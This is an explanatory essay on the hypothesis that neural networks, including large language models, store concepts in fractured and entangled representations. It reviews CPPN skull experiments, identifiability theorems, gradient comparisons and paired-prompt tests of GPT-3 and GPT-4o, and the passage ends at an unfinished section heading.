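# Indirect evidence of fractured and entangled representations in large language models

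## Fracture, entanglement and why a language model's units cannot be viewed as pictures

A neural network is a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds the results and passes the sum through a fixed function called its activation function. Training sets the weights, usually by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which compares the network's outputs with the desired ones, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats. A large language model is a neural network, typically with billions of weights, trained this way to predict the next piece of a text.

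A network's representation is the way it encodes information and procedures in its weights and internal activity. SGD scores only the outputs, so two networks can give the same answers with very different representations. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) hypothesise that networks trained towards a fixed objective tend to store one concept in scattered pieces and to tangle together abilities that ought to be separate. They think large language models may have the same fault, even when their answers are good. They call the opposite hope, that good internal organisation arises by itself as models grow, representational optimism.

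The hypothesis is hard to check in a language model because directly inspecting a large model, by reading or altering its units and circuits, gives only partial views. Much of the argument therefore rests on indirect evidence, which means inferring what is inside a model from its outputs, or from how those outputs change after further training or edits to the weights. The ideas behind that evidence come from a network small enough to inspect completely.

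### Drawing every unit of a small network

A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) draws a single image, one pixel at a time. It takes the pixel's horizontal position x, its vertical position y and its distance d from the centre, plus a constant, and returns the pixel's hue, saturation and brightness. Running it once for each position on a 256 by 256 grid produces all 65,536 pixels of the image.

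That picture shows the network's output for every possible input, whereas an image from a text-to-image program is just one of many possible outputs. Hidden units can be pictured in the same way. Colouring each pixel by how strongly one unit responds there, with red for low values and blue for high, gives a picture of that unit's response to every input. Pictures of all the units together show the whole calculation, from the input coordinates to the finished image.

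CPPNs also mix activation functions that make regular patterns easy to produce. A unit that computes a bell curve of x gives the same value at x and −x, so its output is symmetric from left to right, as is the output of any later unit that takes x only through it. A unit that computes a sine of x produces stripes.

### Two networks, one skull

Picbreeder was a website where visitors bred CPPN images. The site showed 15 pictures, the visitor picked favourites, and an evolutionary algorithm called NEAT mutated and crossed the networks behind them to produce the next 15. NEAT starts with very small networks and adds units over the generations, changing the wiring as well as the weights. Visitors could publish a result for others to evolve further, and the site set no target. One lineage ended in a picture of a skull, whose left-right symmetry had appeared between iterations 20 and 36, long before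 the picture looked like a skull.

Kumar and his co-authors wanted a second network with the same output as the evolved skull network but a different history. SGD got stuck in all three attempts to train a network with NEAT's irregular wiring, in which connections jump over layers. So they first converted the evolved network into ordinary dense layers. Each unit kept its activation function, and wherever a connection skipped layers, a chain of units that copy their input passed the value along. The converted network performs exactly the same calculation as the original. They then filled this layered design with new random weights and trained it by SGD to reproduce the skull, using every pixel at each of 100,000 steps, which produced a skull that looks the same as the evolved one.

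The pictures of the units look nothing alike in the two networks. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and distinct units correspond to the outline of the skull, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. Only 24 of its unit pictures are new; the others repeat patterns from earlier layers. The SGD network's pictures show fine, irregular patterns, many of which look little like a skull. The left and right halves of the pictures seem to match only at the output, after 12 layers.

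Kumar and colleagues also moved one weight at a time up and down, keeping the others fixed, and redrew the image at each step. In the evolved network, one weight widens the mouth. Another makes the skull wink, which breaks the symmetry, but smoothly and in one place. In the SGD network, changing a weight breaks up the picture, and they report that all the weights produce similarly meaningless distortions.

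In a sweep, the experimenter changes a weight and watches the output without needing to look at the hidden units, so the evidence about those units is indirect. In this one case, the experimenter can also check the sweeps against pictures of the units, and the two agree.

### What the terms mean

Fracture means that a network holds one concept or procedure in several separate pieces and uses each piece in a different context. In the team's second example, a butterfly, the SGD network encodes the left and right wings separately, although they have the same pattern.

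Entanglement means that abilities that should be independent share machinery, so changing one disturbs the other. The third example, an apple, shows this most clearly. The evolved apple network has a weight that only swings the stem. In the SGD version, varying a weight to resize the apple also alters the stem, and the stem's colour changes along with the background's.

A fractured entangled representation (FER) has both faults. Its opposite, a unified factored representation (UFR), stores each concept once and keeps independent abilities separate. Kumar and colleagues treat a perfect UFR as an ideal that may be unattainable in practice, so the terms describe two ends of a scale.

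A much smaller case makes the difference exact. Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, use the V-shaped function y = |x| and units of the type called ReLU, which pass positive numbers through and turn negative ones into zero. One way to build the V is

y = k · (ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)), with k = 1.

Change k and both arms of the V steepen together. Another way is

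y = a · ReLU(x) + b · ReLU(−x), with a = 1 and b = 1.

The two networks give the same output for every x, but changing a tilts only the right arm. The symmetry is built into the network with k, while the network with a and b is symmetric only because those two numbers happen to match, so changing either one can break the symmetry.

Lehman and Stanley caution that the same data usually fit several good unifications. For example, between −1 and 1 the V is also one tooth of a repeating triangle wave, and a network that had unified the data as a wave might naturally vary in frequency instead of slope. Whether something counts as one concept therefore depends partly on which regularity the observer has in mind. Hardly anyone will dispute the symmetry of a skull, but with a language model the experimenter has to decide which tasks are really the same task, and people can reasonably disagree about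 that.

### The basis objection

The unit pictures may be misleading for a mathematical reason. A layer's activity is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Those axes are one choice among many. A concept might lie along a diagonal, spread across all the units, and an orderly representation would then look disordered when viewed one unit at a time.

Suppose the V can also move up and down, and the network computes

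y = (u + v) · |x| + (u − v).

The slope and the height are separate factors, but in a different basis from u and v. Raising u and v by the same amount changes only the slope, and raising u while lowering v by the same amount changes only the height. Sweeping u or v alone changes both, which makes the factors look entangled.

Kumar and colleagues answered in two steps. First they applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a layer's activity varies most, and redrew the SGD skull's pictures along those directions. The pictures were slightly better organised, but still far less so than the evolved skull's. Because this tested only one of infinitely many alternative bases, they also ran sweeps that favour no basis. They picked a random layer and a random column of its weight matrix, then pushed the column in a random direction, which amounts to sweeping a single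 weight after a random rotation. The evolved network's output still changed in meaningful ways and respected the symmetry, while the SGD network still produced meaningless distortions.

This answer is stronger on fracture than on entanglement. In the network with u and v, a push in any direction leaves the V symmetric, because no weight treats the two arms differently. In the network with a and b, almost every push breaks the symmetry, because only an equal push on both preserves it. So if random pushes nearly always break the skull's symmetry, it is hard to argue that the network stores that symmetry once in some hidden basis. Random pushes reveal less about entanglement, because they mix independent factors even in a perfectly factored network. A messy result therefore does not rule out a direction that moves only the mouth.

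That possibility may well hold for transformers, the architecture behind nearly all large language models. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) describes how a network can keep its predictions about independent parts of the world in subspaces at right angles to one another, with no single unit devoted to any part. For parts of dimension d₁ to dₙ, a joint description needs d₁ × … × dₙ dimensions, while a factored one needs only (d₁ − 1) + … + (dₙ − 1). With five parts of dimension three, that is 243 dimensions against 10. Viewing such a network one unit at a time could make a well-organised representation look disordered.

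### How much three pictures can carry

The comparison covers images of a skull, a butterfly and an apple. Kumar and colleagues judged fracture and entanglement by eye and did not score either, so the size of the difference between the two kinds of network is unmeasured. They say they chose the printed sweeps to show both kinds in their best light while staying representative of the majority. This is a fair way to choose, and readers can check the selection against the complete published set for all three images.

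A more serious problem is that the paired networks differ in much more than their training method. The evolved skull network grew from a tiny one through a long line of ancestors that people found interesting. The SGD version started at full size, with dense random weights and one fixed target. Any of these differences might explain why the SGD version is more disorganised. The activation functions are not the explanation, since plain ReLU networks trained on the same three images were just as disorganised.

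Kumar and colleagues do not blame SGD itself. They cite a 2011 experiment in which Brian Woolley and Kenneth Stanley gave NEAT Picbreeder images as explicit targets, with no people choosing. The resulting networks were more bloated than the originals, which suggests that the fixed target matters more than the algorithm. *The AI Picbreeder Experiment*, later work by Sakana AI, supports this. AI agents replaced the visitors, and a skull they evolved changed smoothly under perturbation and was less fractured than one optimised directly by gradient descent.

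Gradient descent can also produce more regular units if the training is modified. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, repeated the butterfly comparison and got the same disorder from ordinary training. They then added a second network to compress the first one's internal activity through a narrow bottleneck, and penalised the first network when its activity compressed poorly. The butterfly's units became more regular and more often symmetric, although the outcome varied with the random starting weights. One of the successful networks had many redundant units with regular patterns, so a regular set of pictures does not by itself establish that a concept is represented in only one place.

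These results also come largely from one circle of researchers. Lehman and Stanley co-wrote the original comparison, the forgetting study and the butterfly follow-up.

The biggest difference between the SGD skull network and a language model is the amount of training data. The skull network was trained on one skull. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen with two skulls, or eight, or trillions. The network might at some point unify what it has learned about skulls, or it might just add more fractured representations as its error falls. They leave the question open. The three pictures therefore show that a network can produce perfect output with poor internal organisation, but not how often this happens in a model trained on a large part of the internet.

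### What a language model hides

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for every token, and this vector is the hidden state. The last hidden state then has to become a prediction. For each token y in its vocabulary the model stores another vector, and multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up gives y a raw score, its logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, write the step as

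P(y | x) = softmax(emb(x)ᵀ unemb(y)),

where x is the text so far, emb(x) is the last hidden state and unemb(y) is the stored vector for y. The formula ties the outputs to the final layer only. Results derived from it, as Lee and colleagues stress, say nothing by themselves about the layers before.

A transformer's units can be viewed as pictures when two numbers specify each input. Sheppard and his colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, arithmetic that wraps around at 97 like the hours on a clock. Each of the 9,312 possible problems is defined by two numbers, so plotting one number on each axis turns every unit's response into a picture. The model solved at least 99% of its training problems in under 1,000 steps but needed about 79,000 to solve the problems it had never seen. Over that period, Sheppard and his colleagues saw regular patterns slowly sharpen in the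 units.

Text inputs cannot be laid out along two axes, so a unit's responses to them cannot be shown as a picture. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about 10⁴⁷ different prompts of ten tokens, and real prompts can run to thousands of tokens. A researcher can collect texts to which a unit responds strongly, but this sample may miss the contexts in which the unit does something else.

Many units are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) says that units in large language models rarely seem to match one clean feature of the input. It explains this by superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are almost at right angles. Elhage, Hume and colleagues built small networks to demonstrate this, including one that had to pass five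 features through two dimensions and recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when all five were usually present, but it stored more than two, with some interference among them, when each feature was rare.

Toy networks suggest that superposition can occur without entanglement, although Kumar and colleagues suspect that polysemantic units are a consequence of fractured and entangled circuitry. Elhage and colleagues show that sharing units is efficient when features are sparse, since two rare features seldom occur together and the activation function can filter out small amounts of noise. A unit that responds to both poetry and plumbing need not make the model worse at either. The two would be entangled if changing one disturbed the other, and a list of the things a unit responds to does not show whether this happens.

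Not every feature is a direction. Lee and colleagues list studies that found days of the week and months of the year arranged in circles inside language models such as GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B. Searching for a single "Tuesday" direction would give a misleading picture of that arrangement, so direct inspection also depends on guessing the right shape beforehand.

The companies that make many commercial models keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot examine the models' units. They get only text and sometimes the probabilities of a few likely tokens.

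### What indirect tests look for

The two skull networks return the same colour at every pixel, so no test of their outputs could tell them apart, and researchers had to change the weights to reveal the difference. Language models are easier to examine in one respect, because no model handles its enormous input space perfectly, and its errors may show how it works. Kumar and colleagues expect fracture to show most where training data are thin. They also warn that a newer model may stop making an error only because it covers more inputs, while its underlying representations remain fractured.

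One possible sign of fracture is that a model's success depends on irrelevant content. A model that totals pencils correctly and chickens wrongly, as GPT-3 did, may be using different machinery for each, since the addition is the same. This is weak evidence, because a model with one sound procedure for adding could also fail on chickens if it misread the sentence before adding.

A change that fails to spread is another sign of fracture. In a hypothetical case from Kumar and colleagues, a model has one set of circuits for arithmetic in calculus and another for arithmetic in physics. Teaching it a better method of arithmetic in calculus will then not improve its arithmetic in physics. The network with a and b behaves this way, since training it only on positive x never moves the left arm of the V. To look for this in a language model, an experimenter must train it, or have someone else train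 it, and then test it on material left out of the training.

Entanglement should have the opposite effect, with a change spreading where it should not. Kumar and colleagues imagine an image generator in which changing a person's hair colour also changes the trees behind them. Lehman and Stanley consider training a face-drawing network to open the mouth, using only the mouth's pixels. The rest of the face can stay coherent if the representation is unified and factored, but will probably distort if it is fractured and entangled. In Lehman and Stanley's experiments with the V, however, a new slope too far from the old one could also break the unified network, even though it could in principle represent the new slope. Damage elsewhere after a large or poorly matched update is therefore weak evidence of entanglement, and small, compatible changes are a better test.

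## What outputs can determine about the inside, in theory

Mathematicians call a class of networks identifiable if any two networks in it that give the same output for every input must also be the same inside, apart from harmless differences. Identifiability theorems vary in which differences they treat as harmless, which part of the network they cover and how closely the outputs must match.

Two networks can have different weights and still compute the same function. Swapping two hidden units in a layer, along with all their incoming and outgoing weights, changes the list of weights but not the function. Some units use tanh, an S-shaped activation function with tanh(−z) = −tanh(z). Reversing the sign of such a unit's bias (the constant it adds to its sum) and of every weight into and out of it also leaves the function unchanged, because the reversals cancel. Neither change affects whether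 a concept is fractured. If networks with the same outputs could differ only in these ways, their outputs would fully determine whether a concept is fractured.

### Small networks with exactly known outputs

A tanh network with one hidden layer is irreducible if no such network with fewer hidden units computes the same function. According to *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks* (2023), Sussmann proved in 1992 that two irreducible networks compute the same function if and only if exchanging units and negating their weights turns one into the other.

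Fefferman (1994), in *Reconstructing a neural net from its output*, extended the result to tanh networks with any number of layers. A short account by Fefferman and Markel, *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, describes the network as a black box. An observer can feed in any input and read the output, but can't look inside. In principle, that is enough to work out the number of layers, the number of units in each layer, and all the weights, up to swaps and sign changes.

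The proof depends on knowing the output perfectly. Fefferman and Markel reduce the problem to one input t and one output, then let t take complex values. Their activation function, tanh(z/2), goes to infinity at certain imaginary values of z, and such points are called poles. A unit in the first layer computes tanh((ωt + θ)/2), where ω is its weight and θ its bias, so its poles lie at

t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ) / ω, for every whole number m.

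These points are evenly spaced along a line. Their spacing determines ω up to its sign, and their position then determines θ. In the second layer, infinitely many poles accumulate around each pole of the first, and the pattern repeats with each further layer. The number of levels of accumulation determines the network's depth, and the arrangement of poles at each level determines the weights.

Measurements of limited precision cannot recover this geometry. A hidden unit with an outgoing weight of one billionth barely changes the output at any real input, yet it adds its own set of singular points. Two networks of different sizes can therefore have arbitrarily similar outputs.

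Fefferman's theorem also has conditions on the weights. All weights and biases must be non-zero, and the biases within a layer must differ in absolute value. The ratio of two weights leaving the same unit must not equal any fraction with a denominator up to 100 times the square of the number of units in the receiving layer. Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, point out that randomly drawn weights would almost surely meet these conditions. They add that practitioners would hardly call such networks typical, since every unit must connect to every unit in the next layer.

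The conditions also exclude networks that matter for the study of fracture. Suppose two units in a layer are clones, with the same bias and the same incoming weights. The output depends on their outgoing weights only through the sum, so changing those weights from 3 and 1 to 2 and 2 would leave it unchanged. Any uniqueness theorem therefore has to exclude clones, and Sussmann's irreducibility condition does so because one unit could replace both. But clones are also the simplest case of a network representing the same thing twice, so the theorems apply only to networks without this basic form of redundancy.

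Redundancy can also occur without clones. Vlačić and Bölcskei consider the clipped ReLU, ρ(x), which rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is flat elsewhere. For every x,

ρ(x) = ½ρ(2x) + ½ρ(2x − 1).

One unit produces the whole ramp on the left side of the identity, while on the right one unit produces the lower half and another the upper half. The two sides are equal everywhere, so no test of the outputs can detect this fracture. Vlačić and Bölcskei use the identity to build infinitely many different clone-free networks that all output zero. They also show that for some activation functions arbitrarily close to the clipped ReLU, excluding clones does guarantee uniqueness. Whether outputs determine the inside of a network can therefore depend on differences in the activation function that are too small to measure.

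### Why the skulls do not contradict the theorems

If the two skull networks met the conditions of Fefferman's theorem and agreed exactly at every input, the pictures of their units would match, apart from their order and some swaps of red and blue. The pictures do not match, but this does not contradict the theorem, because it does not apply to this pair.

Kumar and colleagues describe the two networks as having identical output behaviour, and their images do look the same to a viewer. However, training by SGD usually brings the colour values close to their targets without making them exactly equal. The comparison also covers only a finite grid, whereas Fefferman's observer knows the output for every input. The networks could match at every grid point and still differ between the points or beyond the edges of the picture. The theorem also does not cover this architecture, because the networks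 mix tanh with other activation functions.

### The last hidden state of a language model

The final step of a language model is a softmax that turns the last hidden state emb(x) and the stored token vectors unemb(y) into probabilities. *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proved that if two such models give every token the same probability after every text, their last hidden states differ only by an invertible linear map: emb′(x) = A · emb(x), with the same matrix A for all texts.

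The proof is short. Take two tokens, y₁ and y₂, and divide the probability of one by that of the other. The denominator of the softmax cancels, and taking logarithms leaves

log P(y₁ | x) − log P(y₂ | x) = (unemb(y₁) − unemb(y₂))ᵀ emb(x).

The left side is the same in both models, so each pair of tokens gives one linear equation connecting their hidden states. If a hidden state has M numbers, M pairs of tokens give M equations, which together read

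L′ᵀ emb′(x) = Lᵀ emb(x),

where the columns of L and L′ are the differences between the stored vectors. If both matrices are invertible, solving for emb′(x) gives the matrix A.

Invertibility requires at least M + 1 tokens with sufficiently varied vectors, a requirement Roeder and his co-authors call the diversity condition. Language models usually have more than enough tokens. The smallest GPT-2, for example, has hidden states of 768 numbers (M = 768) and a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

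An invertible linear map preserves what can be read from a hidden state with a weighted sum, but it can change the angles between directions. If a weighted sum of one model's hidden state shows whether a text is in French, some weighted sum of the second model's hidden state does too. However, a linear map can send the perpendicular directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0.1) and (1, −0.1), which are nearly parallel, and the stored token vectors can be adjusted to keep every probability the same. Two factors could therefore occupy perpendicular directions in one model and almost the same direction in another, even though the models' outputs are identical. *Transformers learn factored representations* describes factors in perpendicular subspaces, an arrangement that outputs alone cannot confirm, even at the last layer.

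The theorem, like the formula it rests on, covers only the last layer, which is a bigger limitation for the study of fracture. If a model used separate procedures for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, they would lie in earlier layers, and a second model could reach the same last hidden state with a single procedure.

Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences, measuring how well linear maps could align the models' hidden states at the last layer and at three earlier ones. The last layers aligned much more closely than the earlier ones. This agrees with the theory, although the models do not meet its main condition because their outputs are not identical. The weaker alignment of the earlier layers does not imply fracture, since two well-organised models could also compute similar outputs in different ways.

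### When outputs are nearly equal

Separately trained models never have exactly equal probabilities, so in practice their probabilities can at best be nearly equal. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) proved in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that models with nearly equal probabilities need not have nearly equivalent hidden states. They measured closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, which is zero only when the two are equal.

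An image classifier can illustrate their construction. Its hidden states form clusters around a circle, one for each label, and each cluster points roughly along the stored vector for its label. A second classifier has the labels in a different order around the circle. Each image's hidden state still points towards the vector for the correct label, so both classifiers choose correctly. Lengthening the stored vectors makes both more confident, and the KL divergence between their outputs shrinks towards zero as the probabilities of the wrong labels do. The order around the circle stays different, and for a suitable reordering no linear map turns one arrangement into the other.

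When Nielsen and her co-authors increased the length of the vectors in this construction from 3 to 18, the KL divergence fell from 0.8866 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map relates two sets of hidden states perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated, never rose above 0.001.

The two classifiers differ in how they rank the unlikely labels. One might give "ship" a probability of one in a million for a picture of a truck, and the other one in a billion. Such differences barely affect KL divergence, but they show up clearly in the logarithms of the probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a second distance, based on how much the two models' rescaled log-probabilities differ in the worst case. If this distance is at most ε, then the dissimilarity of the hidden states, by a measure Nielsen and colleagues also defined, is at most 2Mε.

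The guarantee is weak for models of realistic size because it is informative only when 2Mε is below 1. For the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the distance would have to be below about 0.00065. The guarantee also fails to cover Nielsen and colleagues' own image classifiers. Their hidden states had two dimensions, so the distance would have to be below 0.25, but it was about 1.55 for the pair highlighted in the paper.

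That pair came from training the same network twice on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. The test losses were almost the same, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the truck cluster lay between automobiles and ships in one network and between automobiles and horses in the other. The canonical correlation was 0.55. This is good evidence that networks with similar performance can have different hidden states, but weaker evidence that this can happen when their outputs are nearly equal, because the KL divergence between the two networks was about 1.1, higher than anywhere in the constructed series.

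Larger networks may behave better than the worst case. In a synthetic task, Nielsen and colleagues found that networks with wider layers learned closer distributions and more similar hidden states. Roeder and colleagues saw the same trend in networks trained on image patches, whose representations became more alike as the number of hidden units grew from 64 to 8,192. But this similarity doesn't show that the representations are well organised, because training could have fractured two large models in the same way.

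The construction means that an outsider who sees only the probabilities of the few most likely tokens can miss the information that matters. The logits for the whole vocabulary contain more of it, including the number of dimensions in the final layer, but they describe only that layer.

### One function, many hidden layers

For earlier layers, the clearest results come from networks with no activation function at all. A two-layer linear network computes

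y = W₂W₁x,

where W₁ and W₂ are matrices of weights and h = W₁x is the hidden activity. Choose any invertible matrix Q, replace W₁ with QW₁ and replace W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹. The output is unchanged because Q⁻¹Q cancels, but the hidden activity becomes Qh.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, worked out every setting of the weights that solves a given task in such a network. For a task that links items to their places in a hierarchy, they picked a solution in which the items' hidden activity, when plotted, forms an elephant. The network still solves the task perfectly, although nothing in the task resembles an elephant.

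The same hidden activity can also support different functions, because W₂ can change while W₁ stays fixed. A change in a model's behaviour after training therefore does not prove that its earlier representations have changed.

Braun and colleagues compared solutions by tabulating how similar the hidden activity is for every pair of items. In the full set of solutions, this table can take almost any form, and they call such representations task-agnostic. If the hidden activity and output weights are as small as possible, however, the training data determine the table completely, and Braun and colleagues call the representation task-specific. In task-specific solutions to the hierarchy task, items close together in the hierarchy had similar hidden activity. The individual units still looked arbitrary, because any rotation of the hidden activity works equally well.

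They then asked which kinds of performance favour task-specific solutions. Good performance on new data does not, because a task-agnostic network can have the lowest possible error on a second dataset. Robustness to noisy inputs does not either. Robustness to noise in the weights does. With suitably scaled random noise added to both matrices, the expected error over P training examples is

(‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖² + c) / 2P,

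where X holds the training inputs, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries and c does not depend on which solution the network uses. Only the task-specific solutions with the smallest hidden activity and output weights minimise this expression.

This is a reason to take weight perturbation seriously as indirect evidence, since it responds to internal differences that accuracy cannot reveal. In a task-specific representation, the pattern of similarities follows from the data, but either one mechanism or several could have produced that pattern, so the representation may not be unified.

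Networks with activation functions have some of the same freedom. Braun and his co-authors trained a two-layer ReLU network to recognise handwritten digits. They then altered its weights so that its hidden activity for 1,024 training images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted label for any training image. The probabilities behind those labels were allowed to change, so the result doesn't show that they can be preserved too.

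A stricter test kept the whole function fixed. It compared eight trained networks with versions that had rescaled units, extra units with no effect on the output, or duplicated units with halved outgoing weights. When noise was added to the weights, all of these versions lost accuracy faster than the originals. Those with duplicated units lost accuracy more slowly than the other altered versions, because noise in the copies partly averages out. A noise test may therefore understate this kind of redundancy.

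Braun and colleagues deliberately did not study how training finds a solution. Their results show that a badly organised network can perform perfectly, but not that SGD tends to produce one. In their digit experiment, ordinary training from small initial weights gave a task-specific representation, and the elephants appeared only because the researchers put them there. Kumar and colleagues' hypothesis is about what training usually produces, which only experiments can settle.

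### Two networks that draw the same V

As an illustration of where evidence from weight changes misleads, take again the two ways of building the V, now with a slope of 2. Network A computes

y = w · |x|, with w = 2,

and network B computes

y = a · max(x, 0) + b · max(−x, 0), with a = b = 2.

As before, changing w moves both arms, while changing a moves only the right one.

Gradients measure the difference between A and B. The gradient of the output at an input lists how fast the output changes with each parameter. In A, the gradient is 1 at both x = 1 and x = −1, so the inner product of the two (multiply matching entries and add) is 1. In B, the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), so their inner product is 0. For a small step of SGD, this inner product determines how far training on one input moves the output at the other. If SGD trains each network only at x = 1 until its output there reaches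 3, the output at x = −1 also reaches 3 in A but stays at 2 in B.

Now rewrite B using two new parameters, s and t, with

a = s + t/10 and b = s − t/10.

Setting s = 2 and t = 0 gives the same function as before, and the network can still produce every lopsided V it could with a and b. But its gradients are now (1, 0.1) at x = 1 and (1, −0.1) at x = −1. Their cosine, which is the inner product divided by the product of their lengths, is 0.99/1.01, or about 0.98. By this measure, B now looks almost as unified as A.

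The change of scale causes this. A pure rotation of the parameters, with a = (s + t)/√2 and b = (s − t)/√2, also makes each new parameter affect both arms, but the cosine is still 0.

| Network and parameters | Gradient at x = 1 | Gradient at x = −1 | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, with w | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B, with a and b | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| B, rotated | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 0 |
| B, rescaled | (1, 0.1) | (1, −0.1) | 0.98 |

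Rotating the axes cannot change the result of a gradient comparison, so gradient comparisons avoid one version of the basis objection. They are still open to an objection about scale.

The high cosine correctly predicts how the rescaled network will learn. If that network is trained at x = 1 until its output reaches 3, its output at x = −1 ends at about 2.98. The parameter t could separate the two arms, but it has so little influence that SGD hardly changes it. Sensitivity therefore depends on how the parameters are scaled as well as on what the network can represent. It may be adequate for predicting how a model will respond to further training, but it needs more careful interpretation as evidence of whether the model stores a symmetry once.

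Real networks allow similar rescaling. In a ReLU network, multiplying a unit's incoming weights by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 leaves the function unchanged, but makes the output ten times less sensitive to the incoming weights and ten times more sensitive to the outgoing ones. This can change the cosine between the gradients for two inputs that use only some of the same weights, but it cannot create overlap between inputs that use none of the same weights.

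Comparing pairs of prompts within one model at least keeps the scaling constant, whereas comparing cosines across two models is riskier because the difference may come from scaling alone. The same caution applies to methods that add random noise to the weights, such as the loss kernel, because noise of a fixed size has more effect through some parameters than others.

### Agreement under intervention

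Networks A and B give the same output for every input, and their outputs differ only when someone changes the weights. Thomas (2025), in *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, draws a similar distinction using causal models, where an intervention sets a variable to a value or replaces a mechanism, and the rest of the system responds. Thomas points out that different internal mechanisms can produce the same results under every intervention on observable variables. Telling them apart requires an intervention on the mechanisms themselves.

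The paper proposes energy-structured causal models to make such interventions precise. Each internal variable has an energy function, a score that is lowest when the variable fits the variables that influence it. An intervention replaces one of these functions, and the model settles into a new state of lowest total energy. In a well-organised model, the intervention affects only variables downstream of it. Thomas argues that training to minimise average error systematically produces fractured and entangled representations, because many internal arrangements fit the observations equally well. The paper offers a way to define this problem but reports no experiments, so it gives no evidence of how common the problem is.

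Comparing how two networks respond to edits also requires deciding which edits correspond. Raising w in A has the same effect as raising a and b together in B, so comparing only those edits shows no difference between the networks. They differ because B also allows changing a or b alone, and A has no matching edit. Nobody has a list of matching edits for the billions of weights in two language models.

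Training avoids this problem because an experimenter can define the edit by its result. The experimenter trains both networks to give the same new answer at x = 1, letting SGD find the weight changes in each, and then checks their answers at x = −1. The same procedure works on a commercial language model if the company lets customers fine-tune it.

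## Same operation, different content: paired prompts

Anyone with access to a commercial model can compare its answers to two prompts, whereas fine-tuning it takes money and the company's permission. Paired prompts require the same operation and differ only in content that should not matter, such as which objects are counted in an addition problem. A gap between the two scores may be a sign of fracture, but it may also come from an error in interpreting one of the prompts.

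To solve a word problem, a model has to work out from the sentence which numbers to add, add them, and write down the result. If mistakes at each step are independent, then

P(correct) = P(read) × P(add) × P(write).

A score gap between paired prompts is evidence of fractured addition only if the other steps, such as reading the problem and writing the result, are equally easy for both prompts. Suppose a model uses one procedure to add any kind of object, and always adds and writes the result correctly. If it reads 99% of problems about stationery correctly but only 60% of problems about animals, its scores will differ by 39 percentage points even though it adds both the same way.

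### Pencils, chickens and thumbs

Kumar and colleagues asked GPT-3 (2020) how many things a person with 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers has. It correctly answered 9 in all three trials. When the items were 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it was wrong in all three trials, and the answer they print is 10. Both prompts use the same numbers in the same order, so they are well matched. Kumar and colleagues call the result clear evidence of fracture and entanglement.

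Six trials are too few for that. A model with success rate p succeeds three times in a row with probability p³, which is 5% when p is about 0.37. The result is therefore compatible, at the one-sided 95% level, with a true success rate as low as 37% on the stationery question. Fisher's exact test calculates how often chance alone would separate the two prompts' successes and failures this cleanly. There are 20 ways to place three successes among six trials, and two of them put all three on the same prompt, so the two-sided p-value is 2/20, or 0.10. A model with a 50% chance of answering each question correctly would produce such a split in about one of every 32 pairs, so an author who tries many pairs will probably find one.

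More trials would show whether GPT-3 really answers these two sentences differently, but not whether it is worse at adding animals than stationery. All the animal trials use the same sentence, so they test only one animal problem. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) recall in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest* that the psychologist Herbert Clark described this mistake in 1973. Researchers test a few words or sentences, ignore how much such items vary, and draw conclusions about language in general. Avoiding the mistake requires testing many sentences of each kind.

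In the second example, from April 2025, Kumar and colleagues gave GPT-4o the list 1 5 8 3 12 14 2 and asked it to replace the first, third, fifth and seventh numbers and leave the others alone. All three responses were correct. When they gave the same instruction for the words of "I am coming for tomorrow that way", all three responses were wrong.

Following the instruction makes this sentence ungrammatical, because it requires replacing "I" but keeping "am", and only "I" goes with "am". Two of the three responses, including "We are leaving for today that night", replaced all four correct words, and their only mistake was to change "am" to "are". GPT-4o could evidently find the right positions in a list of words. Kumar and colleagues also suggest that the change may reflect entanglement between grammar and following instructions, which fits the responses better than fracture does. A matched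 pair would use seven unrelated nouns, or a number list with a pattern that the replacements break, such as 2 4 6 8 10 12 14.

The third example uses the image generator that OpenAI added to GPT-4o in March 2025. Asked for a man holding up a hand with an extra thumb, it succeeded every time, but it always failed when asked for an ape doing the same. Kumar and colleagues conclude that the generator can add a thumb but seems to have separate procedures for human and ape hands. Yet two of the three ape images also have missing fingers. One shows a hand with only three ordinary fingers, and the other shows two such hands. The generator may simply be bad at drawing ape hands, and asking it for an ordinary ape hand would have tested this.

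### Familiar tasks under unfamiliar rules

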